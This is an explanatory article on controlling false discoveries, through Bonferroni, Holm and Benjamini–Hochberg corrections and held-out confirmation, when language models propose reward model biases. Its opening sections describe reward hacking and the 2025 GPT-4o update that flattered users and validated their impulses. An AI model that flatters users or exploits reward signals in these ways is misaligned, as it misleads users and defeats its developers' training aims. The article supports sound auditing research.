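# False discoveries when language models propose many reward model biases

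## How language models propose reward model biases, and why some will be false

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number used as the training signal for a language model. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the response people chose gets the higher score. The standard way to interpret the gap between two scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that one response beats another as the logistic function of the first score minus the second. A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.6 about 65%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

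The scores matter because they steer training. As OpenAI describes the process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. After enough updates, any feature that reliably raises the score can spread through the model's output, even if nobody wanted it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Something that looks much like it happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It thought a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse. The company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations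 tracked sycophancy.

Sycophancy, length and overconfidence are known reward model biases, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found all three in a set of five reward models that included the strongest then available. Several of the newer models had the opposite length bias and scored correct answers lower for being wordy. But a researcher who tests only for known biases will miss the others, and some are hard to anticipate. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the frequent goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to one reward signal, which its developers had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, that signal tended to score outputs with those words above outputs without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, yet the habit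 also grew in training samples that lacked the Nerdy prompt.

Hence the idea of having a language model write the list.

### One search, step by step

An attribute is a feature of a response described in words, such as "ends with a question". A candidate is an attribute that a language model has proposed as a bias but nobody has yet confirmed. The outline below follows the search that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran on the open reward model Skywork-V2-8B in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. Searches differ in detail, but this one includes most of the components.

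The search starts with prompts on a topic. Several language models answer each prompt, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model, the proposer, reads the answers to one prompt alongside their scores and lists features that seem to go with high reward. Wang and colleagues did not tell the proposer that it was looking for reward model biases, because they worried it would repeat the ones in its training data. They also inverted the scores, so that the proposer was looking for features of apparently bad answers. A further step groups proposals that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group.

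At this stage, a candidate is a guess about a correlation in a handful of responses, which differ in many ways at once. An answer with more jargon may also be longer and more neatly laid out. Simple correlation does not separate these features, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, so the search uses edited responses instead. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one response that are meant to differ only in whether they have the attribute. A language model called the rewriter makes the edit. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs for jargon, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". When an attribute is rare, the original response can serve as the version without it, which saves a rewrite.

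From these pairs come two numbers. Bias strength is the mean reward with the attribute minus the mean reward without it:

$$\text{bias strength} = \text{mean of } \big[R(x, y_{\text{with}}) - R(x, y_{\text{without}})\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response. Judge winrate is the share of pairs in which a separate language model judge prefers the version with the attribute; ties count half. The judge is a cheap substitute for people, and it has to be there because a positive bias strength is no fault by itself. A reward model ought to pay for correct answers. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias when its bias strength is above zero and its judge winrate is below 0.5.

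The search then drops the weakest candidates and keeps those that do best on the two numbers jointly. A language model reads the survivors and their history and proposes variations, which the search measures on a new batch of prompts. The variations can end up very different from the original candidate. Wang and colleagues trace one line that began with a typo in one sampled response. It went from "minor spelling or typographical errors" to doubled words, both of which the reward model penalized, then to extra spacing and finally to "triple spaces between words", which it rewarded. After the last round, a confirmation step tests the remaining candidates on held-out data, meaning prompts and responses that played no part in proposing, altering or selecting them.

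### Testing a single candidate

Bias strength is an average over all prompts of a given kind, but a search estimates it from a few dozen. Each rewrite also changes the score slightly for reasons unrelated to the attribute. The measured mean will therefore almost never be exactly zero, even for an attribute with no effect, so a researcher needs a way to tell how much of it could be due to noise.

The null hypothesis is that there is no effect in the direction tested, which here means that the bias strength is zero or below. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states null hypotheses of this form for many kinds of model behaviour. One is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. Rejecting the null means claiming a discovery. The test here is one-sided because only a high mean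 reward difference counts as evidence against the null. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null were true (here, if the bias strength were exactly zero). A researcher who rejects whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true null at most one time in twenty.

Both scores in a counterfactual pair belong to the same prompt and nearly the same text, so the natural test is a paired t-test, which works on the differences. Take eight pairs with these reward differences (the numbers are invented):

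1.2, −0.4, 0.9, 2.1, −0.7, 0.5, 1.6, −0.4

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.03. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 0.36, and dividing the mean by the standard error gives t = 1.65. With seven degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is about 0.07, which misses the 0.05 threshold even though a gap of 0.6 is not trivial. If 32 pairs had the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error would fall to 0.18, t would rise to 3.3, and the p-value would be about 0.001. A separate test covers the judge winrate, with the null hypothesis that it is 0.5 or above.

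A false discovery is a candidate reported as a bias although its null hypothesis is true. A test can also miss a real effect, and its power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. With 32 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 and a true bias strength of 0.3 standard deviations, the power is only about one half. Madras and colleagues point out that power is awkward to define for a whole open-ended search, because nobody can list the true effects it should have found, so they count true discoveries instead.

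### Three hundred and twenty candidates at once

The running example from here on is a search that tests 320 candidates on 32 prompts each and sends 10 survivors to confirmation. Each prompt has one counterfactual pair, to keep the arithmetic simple. These figures are realistic. Wang and colleagues compared a single wide round with searches of three and five rounds. Every search tested 320 attributes in total and kept 10, and the single-round search used one batch of 32 prompts.

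Suppose that not one of the 320 has any effect on the reward. Each still has a 5% chance of passing a test at 0.05, so the expected number of passes is 320 × 0.05 = 16. The probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{320}$ if the tests are independent, and the chance of escaping with none is about 7 in 100 million. (If some of the attributes actually lower the reward, fewer than 16 will pass on average. Sixteen is the figure for bias strengths of exactly zero.)

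Ranking candidates by strength of evidence makes the selected ones look even more convincing. If all 320 null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the smallest averages 1/321, or about 0.003, and the tenth smallest averages 10/321, or about 0.03. A search that keeps the ten candidates with the strongest evidence will therefore usually return ten results that each look significant, even though none of the candidates is a real bias.

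The judge would catch some of these false candidates. An attribute that affected neither the reward model's scores nor the judge's preferences could pass both tests only by chance, and if the tests were independent, fewer than one of the 320 would do so on average. But the proposer looks for features that seem bad, and a judge really does prefer responses without some of them, such as triple spaces. A candidate like that passes the judge's test correctly, so only the test of the reward protects against a false discovery.

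A search presumably also turns up some real biases. Suppose 20 of the 320 are real and the tests have a power of one half. At a threshold of 0.05, 10 real biases and 15 of the 300 nulls pass on average, so three in five reported discoveries are false. If 100 of the 320 were real, the same tests would pass 50 real biases and 11 nulls, and fewer than one in five discoveries would be false. The share of false discoveries therefore depends heavily on how good the proposer's guesses are, and a threshold of 0.05 does not fix it at 5% or any other value.

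Language models' explanations of reward model scores often fail when tested. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then added the feature it named to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. On three reward models, between 35% and 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks. Explainers trained on the outcomes of such checks reached 38% to 48%, so more than half of their proposals still failed. Even a pass is weak evidence, because each check used a single response pair, and an edit with no systematic effect can easily move a score in the expected direction by chance. Madras and colleagues, who studied text and image generators rather than reward models, measured false discovery rates of 0.4 to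 0.95 for methods that report a language model's findings without a formal test. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly states, about audits of model errors, that a plausible error pattern "is not automatically a reportable finding".

### Where a search departs from a textbook study

In a standard study, a researcher states a hypothesis before collecting data. Here, the proposer reads the scores first and suggests a candidate because some responses happened to show the pattern. Counting those same responses as evidence for the candidate would be circular. Testing on new counterfactual pairs partly solves this problem, but it returns when the search runs for several rounds, because each round's results shape the next round's proposals.

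The list also contains fewer than 320 separate ideas. A proposer that suggests "adds a disclaimer" will also suggest "opens with a caveat", and a search that generates variations produces similar entries by design. Similar entries tend to pass or fail together. In an extreme case, the 320 entries are 32 ideas, each in ten wordings so close that all ten get the same result. The expected number of false passes is still 16, but the chance of at least one falls from near certainty to about 81%, and false passes come in groups of ten. Ten confirmed biases may therefore reflect a single chance result. Wang and colleagues merge near-duplicates in every round and check the final list by hand, which should help, but two attributes can differ in meaning and still share most of their words on the page.

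The third peculiarity, which helps the researcher, is that a fixed reward model can score new responses for as long as someone pays for the queries. A medical trial, by contrast, has a limited number of patients. Madras and colleagues define the problem with a budget of queries and assume that each output depends only on the current input, not on earlier queries, which is true of an unchanging model. New prompts are also easy to get. Wang and colleagues had language models write theirs from short topic descriptions, and their main expense was the judge. So researchers can rarely justify reporting a survivor based only on the data that selected it. If none of the candidate biases were real, retesting ten survivors at 0.05 on new prompts would yield half a false discovery on average, compared with sixteen from the original 320 tests. Correcting for the number of tests can reduce that number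 further.

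## Corrections for a fixed list of candidates

The classical corrections assume that the researcher fixes the list of candidates before seeing the data that will test them. A search can meet this condition by having the proposer write its 320 attributes from one set of responses, freezing the list, and building the counterfactual pairs from new prompts. Each candidate then gets one p-value. (If a candidate has to pass both the reward test and the judge test to count as a bias, its p-value is the larger of the two.)

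Suppose again that 20 of the 320 candidates are real biases, but that the tests now have a power of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.05, an average of 16 real biases (20 × 0.8) and the same 15 nulls as before pass, so nearly half of the 31 discoveries are false. A stricter threshold reduces both the real biases and the nulls that pass, and how strict it should be depends on what the researcher wants to guarantee. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery, which is practically 1 in this example. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, counted as zero when the search reports nothing. In this example it is about 48%.

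### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With $m$ candidates and a target FWER of $\alpha$, a candidate passes if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, which for 320 candidates and a target of 0.05 is about 0.00016. The proof takes one line. Let $m_0$ be the number of true null hypotheses. Each has a chance of at most $\alpha/m$ of passing, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

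$$P(\text{at least one false discovery}) \le m_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha.$$

The tests need not be independent. Dunn (1961), in *Multiple Comparisons Among Means*, gave an early description of the method for confidence intervals. She thought it was so simple that somebody must have used it already. In her version, the researcher picks the comparisons in advance. They can include everything that might be of interest, and the researcher can later report only some of them.

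A long list increases the required size of an estimate by less than the division by 320 suggests, because large chance results are rare. In Dunn's tables for two-sided 95% intervals with 30 degrees of freedom (31 pairs, in a paired t-test), an estimate must be 2.36 standard errors from zero for two comparisons, 3.03 for ten, and about 4.2 for 250. The requirement is much higher for very small samples. With seven degrees of freedom, as in the earlier example of eight pairs, it is 7.06 standard errors for 250 comparisons.

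The loss of power is still serious. A test with a power of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.05 has a power of only about 0.13 at 0.00016 (using a normal approximation), so Bonferroni would find two or three of the 20 real biases.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) recovers some power without any new assumption. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with $\alpha/m$, the second with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the third with $\alpha/(m-2)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Every candidate before that one passes.

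This works because, by the union bound, all $m_0$ true nulls have p-values above $\alpha/m_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the ordered list, only real effects come before the first true null, and there are at most $m-m_0$ of them, so the threshold at that point is at most $\alpha/m_0$. If all the true nulls have p-values above $\alpha/m_0$, the procedure therefore stops there or earlier, without a false discovery.

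Any candidate that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm's procedure, so Holm argued that his procedure should replace Bonferroni everywhere. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, agree that it is "uniformly better", and suspect that researchers neglected it because Holm described it in terms of rejected hypotheses rather than p-values. Its advantage over Bonferroni depends on how many strong effects the list contains. In one of Holm's examples, four of ten tests have no effect, four have a very large one and two have a moderate one. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure does so with probability 0.565. In a list of 320 candidates with 20 real biases, the gain is negligible, because after ten candidates have passed, the threshold has moved only from 0.05/320 to 0.05/310.

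Holm's procedure also works with any mixture of tests, as long as each yields a valid p-value. A researcher who doesn't know whether an attribute raises or lowers the reward can enter both directions as separate hypotheses. This doubles the list, but Holm proved that the two contradictory claims cannot both pass at ordinary error rates.

### Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

A guarantee against even one error is often more than a researcher needs. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of errors instead. If $V$ is the number of false discoveries and $R$ the number of all discoveries,

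$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right], \quad \text{with } V/R = 0 \text{ when } R = 0.$$

When every null hypothesis is true, any discovery at all makes the share 1, so the FDR equals the FWER. In all other cases it is equal or smaller, which leaves room for a more lenient procedure:

1. Order the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a target FDR, $q$, and give the p-value at rank $i$ the threshold $iq/m$.
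3. Start at the largest p-value and move up the list until one is at or below its threshold. Call its rank $k$.
4. Report every candidate from rank 1 to rank $k$, even one whose p-value is above its own threshold.

The reasoning behind the thresholds is easier to see with a single cut-off $t$ for all candidates. At most $mt$ nulls pass on average, so if $r$ candidates pass, $mt/r$ is a slightly pessimistic estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure amounts to choosing the cut-off that lets through the most candidates while keeping this estimate at or below $q$. In the example with 320 candidates, a cut-off of 0.05 gives an estimate of 16/31, or 52%. With $q$ = 0.05 the cut-off settles near 0.0008, and the search reports about five real biases and, on average, a quarter of a false one. With $q$ = 0.2 the cut-off is near 0.008, for about eleven real biases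 and two or three false ones. (These figures also use a normal approximation, and they treat average counts as if they were exact.)

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One group of results contained 15 comparisons, including one of in-hospital mortality with a p-value of 0.0095. Three comparisons pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, but mortality does not. It has the fourth-smallest p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at that rank is 0.0133, so it passes. The claim that the new treatment saved lives therefore depended on the choice of correction. In the same paper's simulations with 32 real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of them on average and Benjamini–Hochberg 65%.

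The FDR is the share of reported discoveries that are false, averaged over many hypothetical repetitions of the search. If no candidate is real, Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 returns an empty list at least 95% of the time, and otherwise a list that is entirely false. No procedure can lower the false share among only the searches that report something, because in this case it is always 1. A list of ten discoveries made at an FDR of 10% therefore doesn't guarantee that nine of them are real. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Shaffer, 1995) describes a similar and common misconception, that an overall error rate of 0.05 means that on average 5% of the rejected hypotheses are wrongly rejected.

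The original proof covered independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, found a version that works under any dependence whatever: run the same procedure with $q$ divided by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}.$$

This sum is 2.93 for ten candidates and 6.35 for 320.

The table applies all four corrections, at an error rate of 0.05, to ten invented candidates. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 in every row.

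| Candidate | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold | Passes under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | all four |
| Ends with a question | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | all four |
| Names a source | 0.0058 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | all but Bonferroni |
| Adds a disclaimer | 0.0078 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | both FDR methods |
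| Uses a table | 0.0084 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | both FDR methods |
| Thanks the user | 0.031 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Gives exact figures | 0.034 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Avoids contractions | 0.046 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 | none |
| Mentions the weather | 0.21 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 | none |
| Uses semicolons | 0.64 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 | none |

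Without correction, eight candidates pass. Two pass under Bonferroni. Holm adds "names a source" but stops at the disclaimer, whose p-value of 0.0078 is slightly above its threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg starts from the largest p-value, and the first candidate to meet its threshold is "gives exact figures". That candidate and all those with smaller p-values pass, seven in total, including "thanks the user", which narrowly misses its own threshold. Benjamini–Yekutieli works the same way, but the first candidate to meet its threshold is "uses a table", so five pass.

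Benjamini–Yekutieli does better than Holm here, but it won't always. Its threshold rises above Bonferroni's only from the third rank in a list of ten, and from the seventh in a list of 320. Researchers who expect to confirm only a handful of biases out of 320 may well find more with Bonferroni, which also holds under any dependence between the tests and gives the stronger guarantee.

### Which dependence is harmless

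Tests in a reward model search are rarely independent. Many candidates share the same prompts, and often the same original responses. When the original response serves as the version without the attribute, its score enters the reward difference of every candidate measured on it. If the sample includes originals with unusually low scores, the measured bias strengths of all those candidates rise together. The bias strengths of candidates that are near-paraphrases also rise and fall together, because the rewriter makes nearly the same edit for each.

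This kind of dependence is mostly harmless for Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the unmodified procedure keeps the FDR at or below $q$ under positive regression dependency, which means that a higher test statistic for a true null never makes it less likely that the statistics as a whole are high. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics satisfy this condition if the statistic of each true null has no negative correlation with any other statistic. The statistics of real effects may be correlated with one another in any way. The proof covers, for example, the comparison of many treatments with one control group, which is close to comparing many edits of one original response. It also covers a medical trial that measures many outcomes on the same patients, where a patient's general health pushes all the outcomes the same way.

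The theorem does not apply when the list contains opposites, such as "gives more detail" and "is more concise". Their reward differences will tend to have opposite signs, so if chance makes one look strong, the other looks weak, which violates the theorem's condition. The resulting excess error is probably small. Benjamini and Yekutieli report that it is very small at the usual levels for two negatively correlated normal tests, and they call the joint distribution that produces the worst case "quite bizarre". They also consider their own correction very often unneeded and too conservative. In *False Discovery Rate Control via Frequentist-assisted Horseshoe*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Benjamini–Hochberg kept to its target in simulations with both independent and correlated tests, while two popular alternatives, which estimate the share of true nulls from the data, sometimes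 exceeded theirs. Nobody seems to have checked this for the particular correlations among edits proposed by a language model, though. A researcher who wants a proof for any dependence can accept the factor of 6.35, or use a version of Benjamini–Hochberg built on e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

### Duplicate attributes

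The theorem still largely holds when the candidates include paraphrases, but its guarantee can become nearly useless, because the FDR counts each rejected wording as a separate discovery. Suppose a search reports ten discoveries, of which nine are wordings of one real bias and the tenth is a false attribute. The false attribute makes up 10% of the wordings but 50% of the distinct behaviours.

Duplicates of a real bias also make it easier for a false attribute to pass. If the nine wordings have the nine smallest p-values in a list of 320 and a false attribute has the tenth, Benjamini–Hochberg compares the false attribute's p-value with 10 × 0.05/320, or about 0.0016. If the nine wordings are merged into one, the same attribute ranks second in a list of 312, and its threshold is about 0.0003. The eight redundant entries therefore make the threshold roughly five times as high. A proposer that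 tends to restate its best idea will have this effect even if no one intends it.

Duplicates can't dilute the FWER, however, because a single false discovery is an error no matter how many paraphrases surround it. Their only drawback is lower power. In the earlier case of 32 ideas in ten wordings each, Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.05/320 where 0.05/32 would have been enough.

The obvious remedy is to merge duplicates, ideally before testing. The researcher keeps one wording of each idea, chosen at random or for clarity. The choice can't depend on the p-values, because testing all ten wordings and keeping the one with the best result still means running ten tests. Grouping by meaning may miss pairs that read differently but lead the rewriter to make similar changes. Comparing the edited responses on a few spare prompts should catch some of these.

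Merging entries after the test preserves control of the FWER but not of the FDR. If a list has an FWER of at most 0.05, so does any selection from it, because dropping entries can't create a false discovery. But removing eight of the nine wordings from the list above raises the share of false discoveries from 10% to 50%. A researcher who applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 320 entries and then merges duplicates for publication therefore loses the procedure's FDR guarantee.

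### What counts as one family

Every formula so far contains $m$, which depends on the set of tests the researcher counts together. Statisticians call this set a family, and Shaffer calls choosing it "the first and perhaps most crucial decision". Shaffer gives an example from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American schools. A national report compared 40 states and other jurisdictions, and tested each of the 780 pairs at 0.05/780. But officials in a single state care only about its 39 comparisons. They could reasonably test those at 0.05/39, and would then find differences that the national report didn't declare.

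An audit of a reward model involves the same choice. Suppose the 320 candidates are split evenly across twenty prompt topics, with 16 on each. If each topic is its own family, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which is twenty times the threshold for the whole audit. But with an FWER of up to 0.05 for each topic, up to one of the twenty topics will have a false discovery on average (20 × 0.05). If the topics are independent and there are no real biases, the chance that at least one topic has a false discovery can be as high as 64%. Correcting within each topic may suit a team that is responsible for medical prompts and reads only those results, but it doesn't suit a report that presents the findings from all twenty topics together.

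The choice of family tends to matter less for the FDR. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a disputed study of low-level lead exposure in children, which had compared 35 outcomes in three groups. With an FWER method, six outcomes were significant when each group was its own family, but only two when all 35 formed one family. With Benjamini–Hochberg, nine were significant either way. They add that controlling the FDR separately in several families also controls it across all of them together, provided the families are large and none consists only of true nulls.

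An audit can easily violate that last condition. For example, nineteen of the twenty topics might have no biases, while the twentieth has four, all of which the tests find. Running Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 within each topic would then produce false discoveries in about one of the nineteen (19 × 0.05). Over many such audits, roughly a fifth of the reported biases would be false. Running the procedure once on all 320 candidates avoids this.

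Researchers often treat the tests on each model as a separate family. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared how human authors and three language models vary their writing over the years, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately to the 20 feature tests for each model. This is reasonable if the claims are about one model at a time. A family that includes every audit anyone will ever run on a model isn't practical, because nobody knows how many there will be. Shaffer makes a similar point about large social surveys, where controlling errors over every potential comparison would leave almost no power.

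A sensible default is to count as one family everything that could have appeared in the same list of findings, and to decide this before testing. Publishing the number of candidates tested also helps, because readers who prefer another family can then redo the correction. Shaffer quotes the French mathematician Cournot, who described the problem of unreported tests in 1843. An investigator can divide births by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion until the proportion of boys looks unusual in some group. The public hears only about that group, so it can't judge whether the unusual proportion arose by chance.

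### When each error rate fits

Controlling the FWER suits a short list of claims that someone will act on. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend it where a single error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, as when doctors test several new treatments against a standard one and adopt just one of those that do better. A company that plans to retrain a reward model to remove one bias is in much the same position, as is a researcher who will name that bias in public. Whichever findings a reader picks out, the chance that any of them is false is still at most 5%.

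Under the Bonferroni correction, each new candidate makes all the others harder to confirm. Adding 300 poor ideas to 20 good ones cuts the threshold to a sixteenth. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the penalty shrinks as the number of real effects grows, and in Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations its advantage over Bonferroni grew with the number of hypotheses.

The FDR suits screening, where another test follows. Benjamini and Hochberg mention the search for drugs among many chemicals, in which a false lead wastes some work in the second phase but does no lasting harm. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that $q$ may be higher than the usual 0.05 in such cases. For the search with 320 candidates, moving from Bonferroni at 0.05 to Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.2 adds about eight real biases, but also two or three false ones that each use up another batch of prompts. Most researchers would accept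 that trade-off, but it is a poor one if the list goes straight into a publication, because the guarantee applies to the list as a whole, while readers will remember its most surprising entry. A surprising attribute usually seemed unlikely to begin with, so it is more likely than the others to be a false discovery.

A study can also apply both corrections in sequence, using Benjamini–Hochberg to choose which candidates go on to confirmation and then Holm to decide which of those to report. If the second stage uses new data, Holm may need to correct only for the candidates that passed the first stage, not for all 320.

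## Confirming survivors on held-out data

Hypotheses that survive a search need to be confirmed on fresh data, because they were drawn from the data already searched. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, give an extreme example. A scientist samples 20 people, notes their names, and then proposes that at least 99% of all people have one of those names. The hypothesis fits the sample perfectly, but almost any second sample would refute it.

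### Why a clean split works

Suppose a search has ended with ten survivors, and the researcher builds counterfactual pairs from prompts and responses that played no part in it. From this point on, the ten are a fixed list. A survivor with no effect on the reward may owe its place to luck, but the luck was in the old pairs. Its chance of a p-value at or below 0.005 on the new ones is still at most 0.005, so by the union bound the chance of any false discovery among the ten is at most 0.05. This is true whatever data the search happened to use, so it is also true on average:

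$$P(\text{any false discovery}) = E\big[P(\text{any false discovery} \mid \text{search data})\big] \le 0.05.$$

*Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum, 2017) uses the same two steps in its proof. The argument holds however the search chose its survivors. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) points out that the selection can be ad hoc and adaptive, and an ordinary test still works afterwards. This suits a search by language models, because nobody can write down the rule they use to choose.

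The held-out test's guarantee also applies separately to each possible list of survivors, whether the search chose them well or badly. Bonferroni on the full data doesn't guarantee this. Neufeld and colleagues simulated datasets in which one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none, then put a Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence interval around whichever candidate ranked first. The interval contained the true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where a candidate with no effect ranked first.

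Only the survivors count as tests, so with ten survivors in the running example, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005 instead of 0.05/320. For a test with a power of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.05, this less strict correction raises the power from 0.13 to 0.46. Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg likewise use $m$ = 10.

Researchers can also use the search results to decide the order in which to test survivors. In fixed-sequence testing, the simplest of several ordered methods that Zhao and colleagues discuss, they test survivors one at a time, most promising first, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first failure. A false discovery can occur only if the first true null in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 0.05. If the top survivor is real, it passes with probability 0.8, compared with 0.46 under Bonferroni. But one unlucky failure ends the testing, so if all ten survivors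 were real, the method would confirm 3.6 of them on average, compared with 4.6 for Bonferroni.

### The price of splitting

The pairs used in the search can't count as confirmation. The held-out test covers only survivors, so any real bias that the search dropped is lost. This loss is severe when effects are small. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, in a sample of 100, the only real effect among 100 hypotheses has the highest mean 99% of the time if its size is 0.5 standard deviations, 50% if it is 0.25, and 8% if it is 0.1.

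The statistician David Cox analysed both costs together in 1975, in an idealised case that Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, sets out again. There are $m$ groups of normally distributed measurements, and exactly one group has a true mean above zero. The researcher uses a share $p$ of each group to find the one with the highest mean, then tests only that group on the remaining share, with no correction. Success means picking the right group and getting a significant result. If $\Delta$ is the true mean divided by its standard error in the full data, the probability of success is

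$$\Phi\big(\Delta\sqrt{1-p} - k_\alpha\big) \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(v)^{m-1}\, \phi\big(v - \Delta\sqrt{p}\big)\, dv,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and $k_\alpha$ is the critical value (1.645 for a one-sided test at 0.05). The first factor is the power of the held-out test. The integral is the chance that the right group wins the search. Raising $p$ improves the second and weakens the first.

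Cox compared splitting with a test that takes the highest mean in the full data and corrects for $m$ groups. With ten groups, $\Delta$ = 4 and a significance level of 0.01, splitting succeeds 54% of the time at $p$ = 0.2, 64% at 0.4 and 53% at 0.6. The full-data test succeeds 82% of the time, and it had the higher success rate in every case Cox tabulated. He estimated the efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which Vovk considers quite high for a method that allows so much freedom.

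Cox's table stops at ten groups, and correcting for a longer list on the full data requires more pairs. According to Zhao and colleagues, a single two-sided t-test needs 787 pairs to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with a power of 0.8. A Bonferroni correction raises this to 1,335 pairs for 10 hypotheses and 1,713 for 50. With 50 or more hypotheses, it would therefore take fewer pairs to use half the data to choose one hypothesis and the other half to test it, provided the first half correctly identified the one real effect.

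When the pool of data and the list of candidates are both fixed, testing every candidate on all the data still detects a real bias more often than splitting the data, at least with 320 candidates. Suppose there are 64 prompts, each with one pair per candidate, and one real bias strong enough that a test on 32 pairs has a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 level. Testing all 320 candidates on all 64 pairs detects it with probability 0.46. Searching on 32 pairs, keeping the best ten candidates and testing those on the other 32 pairs detects it with probability 0.34, because the real bias reaches the top ten only about 73% of the time. These figures, like those in the table below, use a normal approximation.

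*On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2022) gives a general reason to expect this. For any method that selects hypotheses and then tests them, some method defined on all possible hypotheses rejects at least as many at the same error rate. Goeman and Solari call the result trivial, since the two steps together already form such a method. The result doesn't show how to build a better one. In an open-ended search, the set of possible hypotheses includes every attribute that the proposer might have written if the scores had been different.

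These comparisons also assume that every candidate has a measurement on every prompt, as when doctors record many outcomes for the same patients. In a reward model search, each candidate needs its own rewrites and scores, so pairs not used on one candidate can go to another. The 1,280 pairs needed to give all 320 candidates four more prompts each could instead give ten survivors 128 each, which reverses the result. The table shows four ways to allocate 11,520 pairs when 20 of the 320 candidates are real biases of the strength just described and the target FWER is 0.05.

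| Design | Bonferroni threshold | Real biases in the final test | Real biases confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 320 on 36 pairs each | 0.00016 | 20 | 3 |
| Search on 32 pairs each, then 10 survivors on 128 new pairs | 0.005 | 9 | 9 |
| Search on 32 pairs each, then 20 survivors on 64 new pairs | 0.0025 | 14 | 10 |
| Search on 32 pairs each, then 40 survivors on 32 new pairs | 0.00125 | 17 | 5 |

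All three split designs beat the full test. Keeping only ten survivors loses more than half of the real biases before confirmation, while keeping forty leaves too few pairs to confirm most of them. The best number of survivors depends on how strong the biases are, which the researcher won't know in advance but can estimate roughly from the search data.

The search data can also improve the confirmation, for example by settling the direction of a one-sided test or by showing how noisy the reward differences are and therefore how many new pairs to collect. *Powerful Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis via Sample Splitting in an Observational Study* (2026) reports that in observational studies, splitting often has more power than full-sample tests, despite the smaller sample. Tests in these studies have to allow for hidden differences between treated and untreated people, so a well-chosen combination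 of outcomes helps a lot.

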